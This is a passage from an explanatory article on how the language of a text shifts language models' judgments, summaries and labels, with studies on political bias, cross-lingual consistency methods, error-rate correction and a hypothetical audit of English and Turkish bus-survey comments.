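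GPT-3.5 wrote those answers in November 2023. In the spring of 2024, the researchers repeated the test with more models and used a language model as the judge. The answer to the Chinese question was more favorable in 68.8% of cases for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. The larger model from each company showed the stronger effect, so better general ability didn't remove it. The effect also appeared with questions from real users.

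To look for a cause in the training data, the researchers then searched a large public collection of web text for passages that matched news articles scripted or selected by the Chinese state. They found matches in 1.64% of the Chinese documents, about 41 times as many documents as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%.

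To test whether scripted articles from state-controlled news can change a model's answers, researchers gave Llama 2 13B extra training on them. After 6,400 articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favorable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Training on other state-controlled news or ordinary Chinese web text had weaker effects. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on extra web text both answered yes. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that China is a democracy.

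This experiment shows that state media can produce the effect, but not how much they contribute to it in commercial models, whose training data is secret. Llama 2's earlier training included little Chinese, and the scripted articles came late in training, when new text tends to have more influence.

The pattern extends beyond China. The researchers compared answers in English and in the national language for 37 countries, including Türkiye, that are each home to at least 70% of their language's speakers. Answers in the national language tended to be more favorable to the government where the press was less free. In a later article for Good Authority, a political science site, the team reports the same pattern for GPT-5.5. Every newer model they tested was still more favorable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

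All these tests changed the language of the question, so they don't show what happens when a model is given an English instruction to summarize Chinese comments about the government. In that case the opinions come from the comments, and the model's own leaning has fewer ways to affect the summary. It could still influence which criticisms the model states as fact and which it attributes to "some commenters".

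### Death tolls by language

Numbers make such differences easier to measure. In *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025) asked GPT-3.5 how many people had died in each of 50 Israeli airstrikes on Palestinian targets and 50 Turkish airstrikes on Kurdish targets. They asked each question 50 times in each side's language.

Death estimates were 34% lower in Hebrew than in Arabic (give or take 11 points), and 33% lower in Turkish than in Kurdish (give or take 12). In Hebrew and Turkish, the model was also more likely to deny that the airstrike had happened or to describe a different event. Counting those answers as zero deaths would increase the average difference to more than 50%. A small test with GPT-4 on ten airstrikes from each conflict showed the same tendency.

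The higher figures weren't more accurate. For airstrikes with Arabic news coverage, the death tolls in the news closely matched those in an independent conflict database, but GPT-3.5's estimates were too high in both Arabic and Hebrew. Steinert and Kazenwadel think the model confused the airstrikes with deadlier and more famous ones, or with running totals for a whole conflict. When it was asked in Turkish about airstrikes on Kurdish targets, its answers often mentioned 13 Turkish citizens whom the Kurdish militant group PKK killed in a cave in 2021.

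Missing coverage may explain the denials. The researchers found a Turkish news report with a death toll for only one of the 50 Turkish airstrikes. A model can't learn a death toll that nobody published in Turkish unless it connects the airstrike with reports in other languages.

### Training data or translation?

A difference between languages can come from what the model learned or from a translation somewhere in the test. Waight and colleagues controlled for translation effects by showing each pair of answers either entirely in English or entirely in Chinese. If translation made answers sound friendlier, it would favor the Chinese-prompted answer in the English version and the English-prompted answer in the Chinese version, so the effect would largely cancel out. The near-even result on other topics also counts against a general translation effect. The extra training of Llama 2 is even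 stronger evidence, because it changed the training data but not the questions.

The airstrike study is less well protected against translation errors. GPT-3.5 translated both the questions it was asked and its answers, and native speakers checked only a sample. Translation usually preserves numbers, but it might misspell a village's name, and the model could then deny an airstrike that it would otherwise have recognized.

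Translation quality may matter for simple facts too. Ahmad and colleagues took questions that Qwen3-8B had answered correctly in English and grouped them by the system that translated their templates. In other languages, the model got 95% right with Google's translations but only 73% with those of two open systems, mBART-50 and M2M100. The second group had 59 questions, and the groups contained different questions, so translation may not be the only reason for the gap.

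Company policy is another cause. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* notes that Chinese regulations require developers to restrict politically sensitive content, which can change answers regardless of the training data. When Waight and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o in Chinese, DeepSeek's answer was more favorable to China for 99% of the questions. The prompt language can't explain that difference because it was the same for both models. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* notes that a developer's region also affects its choice of training data and languages, which makes these causes hard to separate from outside.

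When a claim gets different verdicts in English and Turkish, the city can ask two translators to put the English claim into Turkish independently, then have the model judge each version several times. If the two Turkish versions get different verdicts, the wording is probably responsible. If they get the same verdict and it differs from the English one, the model probably handles the fact differently in the two languages.

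### Claims in the bus comments

The safest approach is to keep the model's knowledge out of the summary as far as possible. Staff can prompt the model to report the claims in the comments without judging whether they are true, and to list checkable claims separately with their comment numbers. They can then look up the law on free travel and use the same answer for both languages.

If there are too many claims to look up, the model can judge each one in the original language and in English, with important names written in both languages. Staff would check the claims where its two verdicts differ and a sample of the rest.

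A swap test would show whether the model hedges more in one language. The city could add 20 true and 20 false claims about well-known facts to a set of comments, writing them in English for several runs and in Turkish for several others. It could then count how many claims the model states plainly, attributes to a resident or leaves out. If the model states fewer of the true claims plainly in Turkish, gaps in its knowledge are probably affecting the summary.

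## Making a model more consistent across languages

Per-language calibration corrects a model's scores afterwards, and searching each language separately changes which comments the model reads. Other methods are meant to make the model's own judgments agree across languages. The city controls only the prompt if it uses a closed model such as GPT-6.1 or Claude, but it can also alter an open model's internal calculations or train it further.

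### Combining verdicts from several languages

The simplest approach is to judge each comment in several languages and take the majority verdict. *When Languages Disagree*, from June 2026, compared this with a more elaborate method, SEMJ (self-evolving multilingual judge), which works as follows:

1. The judge model translates the item to produce versions in four languages.
2. It judges each version separately, giving a yes-or-no verdict and a reason.
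3. The agreement score is the share of pairs of verdicts that match.
4. If the score is 80% or lower, the model judges the versions again with the earlier verdicts and reasons in the prompt.
5. The process stops once the score passes 80%, or after three rounds of reconsideration.

With four verdicts, a single dissent lowers the score to 50%, so only a unanimous result stops the process early.

Suppose the question is whether *Otobüs bir zahmet vaktinde gelse* is a complaint. The model might answer "yes" for the Turkish, because *bir zahmet* sounds exasperated, and "no" for three translations that read like polite wishes. A majority vote would give the wrong answer. SEMJ gives the model the reason for the single "yes" when it judges again.

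The researchers had Qwen 2.5 7B judge whether answers to questions were right. About half the answers were right, so guessing would score 50%. The table gives the percentage of the model's verdicts that were correct.

| Test | One verdict | Vote in one language | Vote across languages | Reconsidering in one language | SEMJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 58.6 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 60.7 | 63.4 |
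| Ambiguous pronouns | 67.0 | 67.9 | 50.4 | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Story endings | 74.5 | 74.4 | 75.3 | 75.6 | 78.8 |
| Reading questions | 62.5 | 62.5 | 63.7 | 63.5 | 63.9 |
| Exam questions | 56.2 | 56.1 | 57.1 | 58.5 | 60.3 |

Repeated votes in one language gained less than a point, probably because a model that misreads a text tends to misread it the same way each time. To test whether other languages add something, the researchers counted an item as solved if any one of several verdicts was right. The share of items solved soon levelled off within one language but kept rising across languages. This measure is generous, though, since four coin tosses would include a right verdict 94% of the time. The vote across languages did no better than chance on two tests, so many of the extra verdicts may have been noise, perhaps from the small model's own translations.

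SEMJ beat reconsidering in one language on all five tests, which is better evidence for it, though its lead on reading questions was only 0.4 points. It also helped larger models. With SEMJ, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on the cause-and-effect test rose from 85.5% to 88.6%, and its kappa rose from 0.18 to 0.27.

Reconsidering can also make a correct verdict wrong. When the languages disagreed moderately, the first round of reconsideration changed about 18% of verdicts and corrected about 12%. If both percentages are out of the same total, a third of the changes made a correct verdict wrong. Accuracy peaked at three rounds, but consistency kept rising after that.

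Changing the prompt takes fewer resources, but the effect depends on which model is judging. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* compared nine prompting strategies on four open models that scored summaries and other texts. Instructions in the language of the text raised the average score Gemma 3 gave by 0.83 points and lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32. For summaries, the strategies that produced the highest scores with one model tended not to do so with another. The city would therefore have to retest its prompt whenever it changed models.

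### Steering a model toward English

As an open model processes a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Steering changes these numbers while the model runs. Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, used 50 parallel questions from each test to calculate the average difference between a model's activations in English and in another language. They then added this difference to the activations for new questions:

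steered activations = activations + γ × average of (English activations − other-language activations)

The number γ sets the strength. When γ is 1, this is the same as the shift step in RoSh, the repair for true-or-false claims described earlier.

The researchers tested Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. Steering made the smaller models more accurate and brought their answers in other languages closer to their English ones. But in two of the three tests, stronger steering could make Qwen 32B more consistent and less accurate. The method also requires a separate calculation for each language, and the researchers warn that it may not work for other uses.

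A more flexible method, INCLINE, multiplies the activations by a matrix *W* instead of adding the same numbers to them. It chooses *W* to minimize the average squared difference between *W* × (activations for a sentence) and the activations for its English translation. *Cross-lingual Representation Learning via Centroid Intervention Fusion* (Sun and Moens, 2026) combines the matrices for several languages into one. The method, CIF, calculates how each matrix differs from one that changes nothing, discards the most unusual differences and averages the rest. CIF uses the same matrix for every language, so it doesn't need to identify the language first, which could help with comments that switch between Turkish and English.

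Averaged over eight tests and four models, CIF scored 2.8 points higher than the unmodified models and 1.6 points higher than INCLINE. But translating the text into English first beat CIF on four of the tests. (Two of the four where it lost were translation tasks, for which translating into English first makes little sense.)

Ordinary prompting can also work better than steering. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) found that putting five worked examples in the prompt improved factual recall more than the paper's own method of changing activations. Manev (2026), in *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, tried to make Gemma 3 12B answer English questions as it would in German, Spanish or Bulgarian. Steering worked on the facts it targeted but disturbed others. In one Bulgarian test, it worsened the results for 182 ordinary subjects and improved them for 36. A prompt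 asking the model to take the perspective of someone from the relevant country worked best overall.

### Training a model to agree with itself

Further training changes the model permanently. The main methods differ in what they treat as the right answer:

- Supervised fine-tuning uses known correct answers in every language.
- English-pivot methods, such as CM-Align and MAPO, use the model's English responses as the reference for other languages.
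- CALM uses the answer that the model gives in the most languages.
- DCO, from Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, trains the model to rank the possible answers in the same order in every language. It needs no correct answers, and a penalty keeps the model close to its original version.
- GRPO has the model answer each question several times and reinforces the answers that earn the highest rewards.

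von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026), in *PolyFact*, compared four of these methods on 58,807 facts in 12 languages. Their version of GRPO gives one point for each language with a right answer, takes off half a point for an answer that isn't among the options, and adds a point if all 12 are right. They trained OLMo 2 7B, whose original training was mostly in English, and the more multilingual Qwen 2.5 7B.

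The table shows the original scores and the change after training. Consistency is the RankC score, which measures out of 100 how similarly a model ranks the possible answers in different languages. "Free answers" is accuracy on a separate test without answer options.

| | OLMo: consistency | OLMo: free answers | Qwen: consistency | Qwen: free answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.3 | 24.6 | 62.4 | 47.7 |
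| Supervised fine-tuning | −0.6 | +1.3 | +3.3 | +2.8 |
| DCO | +5.9 | +6.3 | +5.9 | −0.6 |
| CM-Align | +1.6 | +11.8 | +1.1 | +5.6 |
| GRPO | −0.1 | +8.4 | +1.6 | +9.4 |

DCO improved consistency most, but it didn't help Qwen on questions without answer options. GRPO had little effect on consistency in this test, although the researchers designed it to improve consistency. It mainly helped the models answer in the right language. In one Spanish example, the original OLMo produced "London" internally but failed to turn it into *Londres*. *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) traces many inconsistent answers to this final step of converting the answer into the right language.

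### What held up in a common test

Each of these methods looked promising in its own study, but the studies used different models, languages and questions. *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) tested four methods in the same way. It used Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 3 4B and Aya Expanse 8B, with facts in 17 languages, exam questions in 14 and commonsense questions in 16.

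The table shows the average change, in points, across the three models. The researchers trained the first three methods on all the languages together, while INCLINE works on one pair of languages at a time.

| Method | Facts: consistency | Facts: accuracy | Exams: consistency | Exams: accuracy | Commonsense: consistency | Commonsense: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCO | +16.3 | +15.7 | +9.8 | +1.4 | +11.1 | +4.5 |
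| English pivot (MAPO) | +11.6 | +9.9 | +2.2 | −1.1 | −0.2 | −5.3 |
| CALM | +0.9 | +0.9 | +1.9 | +0.1 | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| INCLINE | −6.5 | −6.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.1 | −0.3 |

DCO and CALM improved consistency for every model on every test, but DCO's gains were much larger. DCO didn't reduce accuracy in this setup, although Gemma lost 0.4 points on exam questions when the researchers trained it on one language pair at a time. The English-pivot method did well on factual questions but lowered Qwen's accuracy on commonsense questions by 13.4 points. CALM gained little because the majority answer was right only 39–60% of the time, depending on the model and test.

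INCLINE's earlier gains did not hold up. Qi and colleagues suggest that the method is sensitive to its settings and to the sentences used to calculate its matrices, so better tuning might help.

The improvements barely carried over to new tasks. Training on facts had almost no effect on exam questions. Training DCO on commonsense questions raised consistency on exam questions by 4 to 7 points, probably because both use lettered options. A city training a labelling model would therefore need parallel comments with the questions and labels it planned to use. It might not need many, since the commonsense training set had only 800 questions.

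### Whether consistency means copying English

A model can become more consistent without becoming more accurate. Qi and colleagues calculated INCLINE matrices from facts and applied them to exam questions. Aya then gave the same letter almost every time, so its consistency rose by 26.5 points while its accuracy fell by 27.2 points, to about the level of guessing.

The main objection to these methods is that they can make a model's answers consistent by carrying over its English answers, including their mistakes and cultural assumptions, to every other language. Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment*, give the example of someone who asks for the emergency number in another language and gets the American 911. They applied four methods to Gemma 3 12B in six languages. All four raised average scores on general knowledge by 0.3 to 2.3 points, but lowered scores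 on questions whose answers depend on local culture by up to 3.4 points. The three methods that involved training also made the model choose British or American answers more often when asked in other languages.

Consistent errors can become more common even when a method doesn't treat English as correct. Suppose a model ranks Paris above Lyon as the capital of France in English, but Lyon above Paris in Turkish. DCO rewards the model for ranking the cities the same way in both languages, but its objective doesn't determine which city should come first. In von Rad and colleagues' test, DCO raised the share of facts that OLMo got right in all 12 languages from 1.7% to 6.4%, but the share it got consistently wrong also rose, from 1.5% to 4.1%. Qwen did better, as its consistently right share rose by 6.5 points and its consistently wrong share by 1.3 points.

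GRPO may also increase a model's reliance on English. After GRPO training, OLMo had 38% more neurons that responded mainly to English, and about a third fewer for Bengali and Swahili. The researchers did not switch these neurons off to see what they do, so the counts are only indirect evidence.

One reply is that copying English often helps, because many models know more facts in English. Another is that a model may become more consistent and still keep its local knowledge. Qi and colleagues tested their trained models on questions such as whether to tip in a restaurant, where the usual answer is yes in English and no in Japanese. Training did not systematically reduce accuracy on 125 questions with fixed options. On 500 open-ended questions, results were mostly stable after DCO, but Gemma lost up to 4.3 points in languages other than English.

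The two studies' different methods may explain why Han and colleagues found a more regular loss. Their three training methods all used English conversations translated into the other languages, so the training data could have favored English-speaking cultures. DCO compares the model's own rankings instead.

A model can also retain local knowledge that it doesn't use by default. Han and colleagues recovered some, but not all, of this knowledge by steering the model toward English in a middle layer and toward the local culture in a later one. In Manev's test, asking for a local perspective raised the share of culturally local choices from 33% to 86%, even though the questions were in English.

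The evidence therefore supports the objection against particular methods, but a model can become consistent without copying English. For the bus comments, the greater risk is misreading tone. If training taught a model to read *bir zahmet* as a polite wish, it would give the Turkish comment and its mild English translation the same score, and both would be wrong. The city can check for this by asking a Turkish reader whether the old or new label is right for each comment whose label changed after training. If most of the new labels match the English ones but the reader rejects them, the model is copying English.

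### What works with a closed model

None of these studies tested whether a method makes a model's summaries more consistent. Most used short-answer questions, and only the prompting methods were tested on judging.

| Method | Access needed | What researchers tested |
|---|---|---|
| SEMJ | Prompts | Judging whether answers are right |
| Prompting strategies | Prompts | Scoring translations, summaries and answers |
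| Steering toward English | Activations | Multiple-choice questions |
| INCLINE and CIF | Activations | Short questions, sentence comparison and translation |
| CALM and MAPO | Training | Questions with fixed options |
| DCO, CM-Align and GRPO | Training | Questions with fixed options and short free answers |

With a closed model, the city can use only the first two methods. Choosing a more consistent judge may be simpler and cheaper than either. Liu, Fan and Fu report a price of $0.16 per 1,000 verdicts with Qwen3.8-27B, so SEMJ's first four verdicts on each comment would cost $0.64 per 1,000 comments, not counting translations and written reasons. Three more rounds would raise the cost of the verdicts alone to $2.56. A single verdict from GPT-6.1 costs $0.82 per 1,000 comments, and its verdicts on exam answers were already nearly consistent.

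The most consistent judge may not be the best for every step. Liu, Fan and Fu also tested how well the three judges detected unsupported statements in summaries in ten languages. GPT-6.1 had a balanced accuracy of 79.2%, compared with 84.9% for Qwen and 85.9% for Jev. The city might therefore use GPT-6.1 to label the comments and another model to check the summary.

SEMJ makes more sense for a small number of disputed comments. The city could have the model label every Turkish comment once in Turkish and once in translation, then show it both verdicts and the reasons for them only where the verdicts differ. Because the model can change a right verdict to a wrong one when it reconsiders, a Turkish reader should decide any case that could affect the ten points.

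## Comparing language groups in the results

Suppose the city reports that English speakers complain about the buses more often than Turkish speakers do. That may be true, or the model may be better at recognizing complaints in English, and the totals would look the same in either case.

### A false gap of six points

In a larger hypothetical survey, each language has 2,000 comments, 30% of which are complaints. The model catches 90% of the English complaints and 70% of the Turkish ones. In both languages, it also wrongly flags 5% of the other comments as complaints.

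| | English | Turkish |
|---|---|---|
| Actual complaints | 600 | 600 |
| Complaints the model catches | 540 | 420 |
| Other comments it wrongly flags | 70 | 70 |
| All comments it flags | 610 | 490 |
| Reported complaint rate | 30.5% | 24.5% |

The six-point gap comes entirely from the model. The English rate is nearly right only because the 60 complaints the model missed and the 70 comments it wrongly flagged almost cancel out.

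A significance test wouldn't reveal the mistake. The usual margin of error for this gap is 2.8 points, so the difference would be statistically significant, and collecting more comments would make it look even more certain.

Labelling errors can also hide a real gap. The model would report 30.5% in Turkish as well if about 39% of the Turkish comments were complaints. Even if the errors were equal, with the model catching only 70% of complaints in both languages, a true gap of 10 percentage points would appear as 6.5.

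### Correcting the rates

The correction needs two figures for each language. Sensitivity is the share of complaints that the model flags, and specificity is the share of other comments that it correctly leaves alone. The reported rate combines them:

reported rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

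The corrected rate for English is (0.305 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.255 ÷ 0.85, or 30%. For Turkish, it is (0.245 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.70 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.195 ÷ 0.65, also 30%. Epidemiologists use this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

The city has to estimate the error rates separately for each language. If it pooled the two languages, it would find a sensitivity of 80% and adjust the measured rates to 34% in English and 26% in Turkish, which would widen the false gap from six points to eight.

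The formula also treats the human labels as correct. If the person labeling the Turkish comments defines complaints more strictly than the person labeling the English ones, the correction will carry that difference into the results. One bilingual reader can label both sets, or the two readers can compare their labels on the same comments in translation.

### How certain the corrected rates are

The city doesn't know the model's error rates exactly. It has to estimate them from comments that people have labelled by hand, and this makes the corrected rates less certain than the reported ones:

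variance ≈ [*p*(1 − *p*)/*N* + *r*² × *S*(1 − *S*)/*a* + (1 − *r*)² × *C*(1 − *C*)/*b*] ÷ (*S* + *C* − 1)²

Here *p* is the reported rate among *N* comments, *r* is the corrected rate, *S* is sensitivity and *C* is specificity. The hand-labelled set contains *a* complaints and *b* other comments. The margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of the variance.

Suppose readers label 200 comments in each language and find that 60 are complaints. The margin of error for Turkish then grows from 1.9 points to 7.2, and for English from 2.0 to 4.7. The Turkish margin is wider because the correction divides by a smaller number when the model is less accurate. The reported gap was 6 points, give or take 2.8, and the corrected gap is 0, give or take 8.6. The city could no longer claim that English speakers complain more, but it couldn't rule out a moderate difference in either direction.

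If the 200 comments are a random sample of each language, the city can do better with the same labels. In the Turkish sample, the model flags 49 comments, of which 42 are complaints, and leaves 151 unflagged, of which 18 are complaints. Applying those shares to the full collection gives:

0.245 × 42/49 + 0.755 × 18/151 = 0.30

This method reduces the margin for the gap from 8.6 points to about 6.1, and labelling 800 comments in each language would reduce it to about 3.6. The first formula is still useful when the hand-labelled set contains extra complaints or comes from another survey, as long as the model makes errors at the same rates there.

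The rates of rare labels are harder to correct. If 2% of comments report an injury, a model with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity will flag 6.7% of comments, most of them wrongly. The corrected rate therefore depends heavily on the estimated false-alarm rate. If the city estimates that rate at 4% instead of the true 5%, its corrected figure will be 3.1% instead of 2%.

### What hand-labelled answers reveal

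*AIn't Nothing But a Survey?*, the German survey study mentioned earlier, is a good example of what human labels can uncover. In about 25,000 answers, people explained why they took part in a long-running survey panel. Two survey researchers independently sorted 5,072 of these answers into 22 categories and agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.91. A more senior expert resolved their disagreements.

GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Mistral NeMo differed greatly in how closely they matched these labels, and only a version of GPT-4o with extra training on hand-labelled answers performed satisfactorily. Without that training, the models recognized some reasons better than others, which changed how common each reason appeared to be.

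The study covers only German, so it can't show whether the models would have done better in English. If they had, comparing German and English answers would have made the two groups appear to take part for different reasons, even if their reasons were the same. The study cites Heseltine and Clemm von Hohenberg, who found that GPT-4 labelled political texts less accurately in other languages than in English.

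Correcting 22 categories is much more demanding than correcting one yes-or-no label, because an answer can end up in any of 21 wrong categories:

reported share of category *j* = sum over all categories *i* of (true share of *i* × probability that the model labels an *i* as *j*)

With 22 categories, each language has 22 × 21 = 462 error rates. Even 5,072 labelled answers provide only about 11 per error rate, and a small survey would have far fewer. It is often more practical to merge categories that the model confuses, or to correct only the few that matter to the comparison.

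### Topics in conversations with Claude

Clio, which Anthropic described in December 2024, groups conversations by topic so that analysts can study them without reading them. It works in four steps:

1. A small model, Claude 3 Haiku, summarizes each conversation. Clio also records other attributes, such as the language.
2. Another model turns each summary into a list of numbers, and a standard algorithm called k-means groups summaries whose numbers are close together.
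3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reads a sample of summaries from each group and writes a title and description.
4. Claude arranges the groups into broader categories.

To compare languages, Anthropic divided a language's share of each group by its share of the whole sample. If Japanese accounted for 5% of all conversations and 10% of those about elder care, the ratio would be 2. Japanese and Chinese conversations did turn out to discuss elder care more often than usual. (Several groups can cover the same topic, so a ratio for one group doesn't necessarily hold for the topic as a whole.)

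Anthropic tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations spread evenly over 15 languages. Staff chose 20 broad topics, and Claude generated narrower ones and wrote the conversations, varying the language, length and tone of the users' messages. Clio summarized and grouped the conversations without access to their topics. It then received the list of 20 broad topics and matched each group to one. It put 94% of the conversations under the right topic, compared with 5% expected from random guessing. Accuracy was 95.4% in English, 94.4% in Japanese, 93.5% in Turkish and 92.7% in Georgian, the lowest of the 15.

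Differences this small can't explain a large difference in what people talk about. If a topic makes up 5% of conversations in each language, and Clio finds 95.4% of those conversations in English and 92.7% in Georgian, the reported shares would be about 4.8% and 4.6%, not counting false alarms. However, overall accuracy can be high even when accuracy on one topic is low, and elder care is much narrower than the 20 topics in the test.

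Real conversations are probably also harder than the artificial ones. Claude wrote each artificial conversation to fit a topic, while real users change the subject, make typing mistakes and mix languages. Claude may also understand its own Georgian more easily than Georgian written by native speakers. However, accuracy on artificial text was only 84% in a second test with 18 harmful topics. Anthropic attributes this partly to overlapping topics and partly to Claude's reluctance to write or label such material.

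A check of Clio's summaries of 200 real conversations found that 96% of the summaries were accurate. Half of the conversations had triggered a safety filter, and the other half were random, with 93% of their summaries accurate. The main fault was leaving out some of the user's requests in long conversations about several subjects. Anthropic doesn't report these results by language, and 100 random conversations would probably include only a handful in most languages. If speakers of one language tend to have longer conversations, Clio may miss more of their topics even if it processes the language perfectly.

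Outside researchers can now study some of this material. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* describes a 2026 pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluator METR used a similar tool called Anthropic Insights. The pilot's public data is aggregated, which protects users' privacy but prevents anyone from relabeling individual conversations to estimate the error rate in each language.

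### Hopes and fears in 70 languages

The 80,508 interviews described at the start came from 159 countries. Besides each person's main wish, concerns and sentiment, Claude labelled their occupation, whether AI had already helped with their wish, and whether they had experienced various benefits and harms or only expected them. Anthropic then compared regions. Here are the results for six of the twelve:

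| Region | Not positive about AI | Worried about jobs and the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | 35.6% | 22.5% |
| North America | 34.5% | 24.6% |
| East Asia | 34.5% | 21.9% |
| South Asia | 30.8% | 21.5% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 26.3% | 18.5% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 24.2% | 18.2% |

The first column, which Anthropic calls negative sentiment, seems to include neutral scores of 4, because its worldwide average is 33%, exactly what remains after the 67% who scored 5 or above.

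Other differences were larger in relative terms. About 18% of people in Sub-Saharan Africa had no concerns about AI, compared with 8% in North America. In Western Europe, 17% of people worried about surveillance and privacy, but only 7% did in East Asia, where more people worried about losing the ability to think for themselves (18%).

Anthropic offers several explanations for the more positive views in poorer countries. People there may see new technology as a way to get ahead, they worry less about jobs, and AI may not have reached their work yet. Claude users in those countries may also be unusually keen on new technology. All of these explanations depend on the labels being equally accurate everywhere. The article gives no accuracy figures for the classifiers in any language and refers readers to an appendix for methods and limitations.

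For an earlier study of emotional conversations, Anthropic tested a sentiment labeller built on Claude 3.5 Haiku on IMDB film reviews, and it was right 92.4% of the time. This offers limited reassurance about the interview scores, because the reviews are in English and are labelled only positive or negative, while the interviews are in 70 languages and are scored from 1 to 7.

For labelling errors alone to produce the gap between Western Europe and Sub-Saharan Africa, the model would have to be much worse at recognizing less positive interviews from Africa. Suppose 33% of people in both regions were not positive about AI, and the model wrongly labelled 5% of the positive interviews as not positive. To produce the reported shares of 35.6% and 24.2%, it would have to recognize about 98% of the less positive interviews from Western Europe but only 63% of those from Sub-Saharan Africa. Such a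 large difference seems unlikely, especially as many of the African interviews were probably in English or French. Labelling errors could still account for part of the gap, and they could easily produce a difference as small as the one between Western Europe and North America.

The figures for people with no concerns are more easily distorted, because anyone whose concerns the model misses entirely is counted in that group. If 8% of people in both North America and Sub-Saharan Africa really had no concerns, the model would report 18% for Sub-Saharan Africa if it missed every concern for only about 11% of the people there who had any. People mentioned 2.3 concerns on average, which makes missing all of them less likely, but some mentioned only one.

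Anthropic could test for this without new interviews by comparing people who used the same language in different countries. If English speakers in Nigeria are more positive than English speakers in the United States, the model's weakness in other languages can't explain the difference, though the model could still misread Nigerian English. Anthropic could also compare Spanish speakers in Mexico and Spain.

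The model sometimes infers the group as well as the opinion. In Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), which uses the same interviews, early-career workers were more worried about losing their jobs than senior workers were. Claude inferred both the worry and the career stage from what people mentioned, and could determine the career stage for only about half. If people mention their careers more often in some languages, comparing languages would also mean comparing different kinds of respondents. Anthropic acknowledges that these inferences could be wrong and recommends confirming the findings with direct survey questions.

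### When the model also labels the controls

Anthropic's study of Claude's values, described earlier, controlled for the task, the topic and users' own values, but the labels for these also came from Claude. If Claude misses politeness in users' Hindi messages, the adjustment will be too small, and some of the users' warmth could be attributed to Claude.

According to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 assigned the labels, and Anthropic checked them by having staff review some by hand and by testing 800 conversations translated into eight languages. The Decoder gives no results from the translation test but reports that Anthropic couldn't rule out some remaining language bias.

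Translation tends to flatten tone, so a labeller could do well on this swap test by labelling translated Hindi consistently and still misjudge the politeness of Hindi that people write themselves.

*Values in the Wild* (2025), the earlier study that supplied the list of values, reports that human reviewers judged the model's extracted values accurate 98.8% of the time. That figure mainly covers the values the model reported, so it may not show how many the model missed. In the bus survey, missed complaints caused the false gap. Of the Turkish comments the model flagged, 86% were complaints, compared with 89% of the English ones, so a reviewer who read only the flagged comments would have seen little difference between the languages.

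## Auditing a mixed-language summary

The city can test its model and prompt in four steps before it relies on a summary of the 1,000 comments. The audit below is hypothetical, and any result without a named source is invented. The model labels each comment "severe" or "not severe" and then writes a summary of 20 points instead of ten, to give staff more points to count.

### Step 1: Change the language of single comments

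A professional translates all 100 Turkish comments into English and 300 randomly chosen English comments into Turkish. The model then labels both versions of these 400 comments, using the same English instruction.

| | Severe in Turkish | Not severe in Turkish |
|---|---|---|
| Severe in English | 84 | 36 |
| Not severe in English | 12 | 268 |

The label changes for 48 of the 400 comments, a flip rate of 12%. The model labels 30% of the comments severe in English and 24% in Turkish, a net shift of six percentage points.

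If language made no difference, the 48 changes would split about evenly, and the gap between the two directions would typically be around √48, or 7. The actual gap is 24:

*z* = (36 − 12) ÷ √(36 + 12) ≈ 3.5

Chance would produce a split this uneven less than once in 1,000 tests. The margin of error for the shift is 3.3 points, so the true shift is probably between three and nine points.

The model then labels every version a second time. Between the two English runs 20 labels change (5%), and between the two Turkish runs 28 do (7%), with about as many changes in each direction. So about half of the 12% would have changed even in the same language. The results are consistent with the model reliably calling 24 comments severe in English but not in Turkish, and changing another 24 labels at random, 12 each way. The random changes cancel out in the totals, leaving 24 more severe labels in English.

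The translations could also have caused the shift. Among the 300 comments first written in English, 27 are labeled severe only in English and nine only in Turkish. Among the 100 first written in Turkish, the numbers are nine and three. The shift is six percentage points in both groups, which suggests that language caused it rather than translation. But the second group has only 12 changed labels, too few to rule out a moderate effect of translation.

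### Step 2: Swap the language of whole groups of comments

Labels for single comments don't show what happens when the model reads the whole collection at once. To test this, the city makes a second version of the collection, replacing the 100 Turkish comments with English translations and 100 of the English comments with Turkish translations. Both versions have the same content, with 900 comments in English and 100 in Turkish.

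Staff decide in advance to track complaints about the cancelled evening route, which appear in 30 English and 30 Turkish comments. For the swap, they pick English comments on other topics, so all 60 of these complaints are in English in the second version. The model summarizes each version 20 times, with the comments in a new random order each time.

The evening route appears in 8 summaries of the original collection and 17 of the swapped one. A gap this large would arise by chance less than once in 100 tests. The complaint about dirty seats, which is in English in both versions, appears 15 times for the original and 16 for the swapped one. The model is therefore more likely to report complaints about the evening route when they are all in English.

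Choosing the concern in advance matters because if staff compared 50 concerns and reported the largest gap, that gap could easily be "significant" by chance.

### Step 3: Count the points from each language

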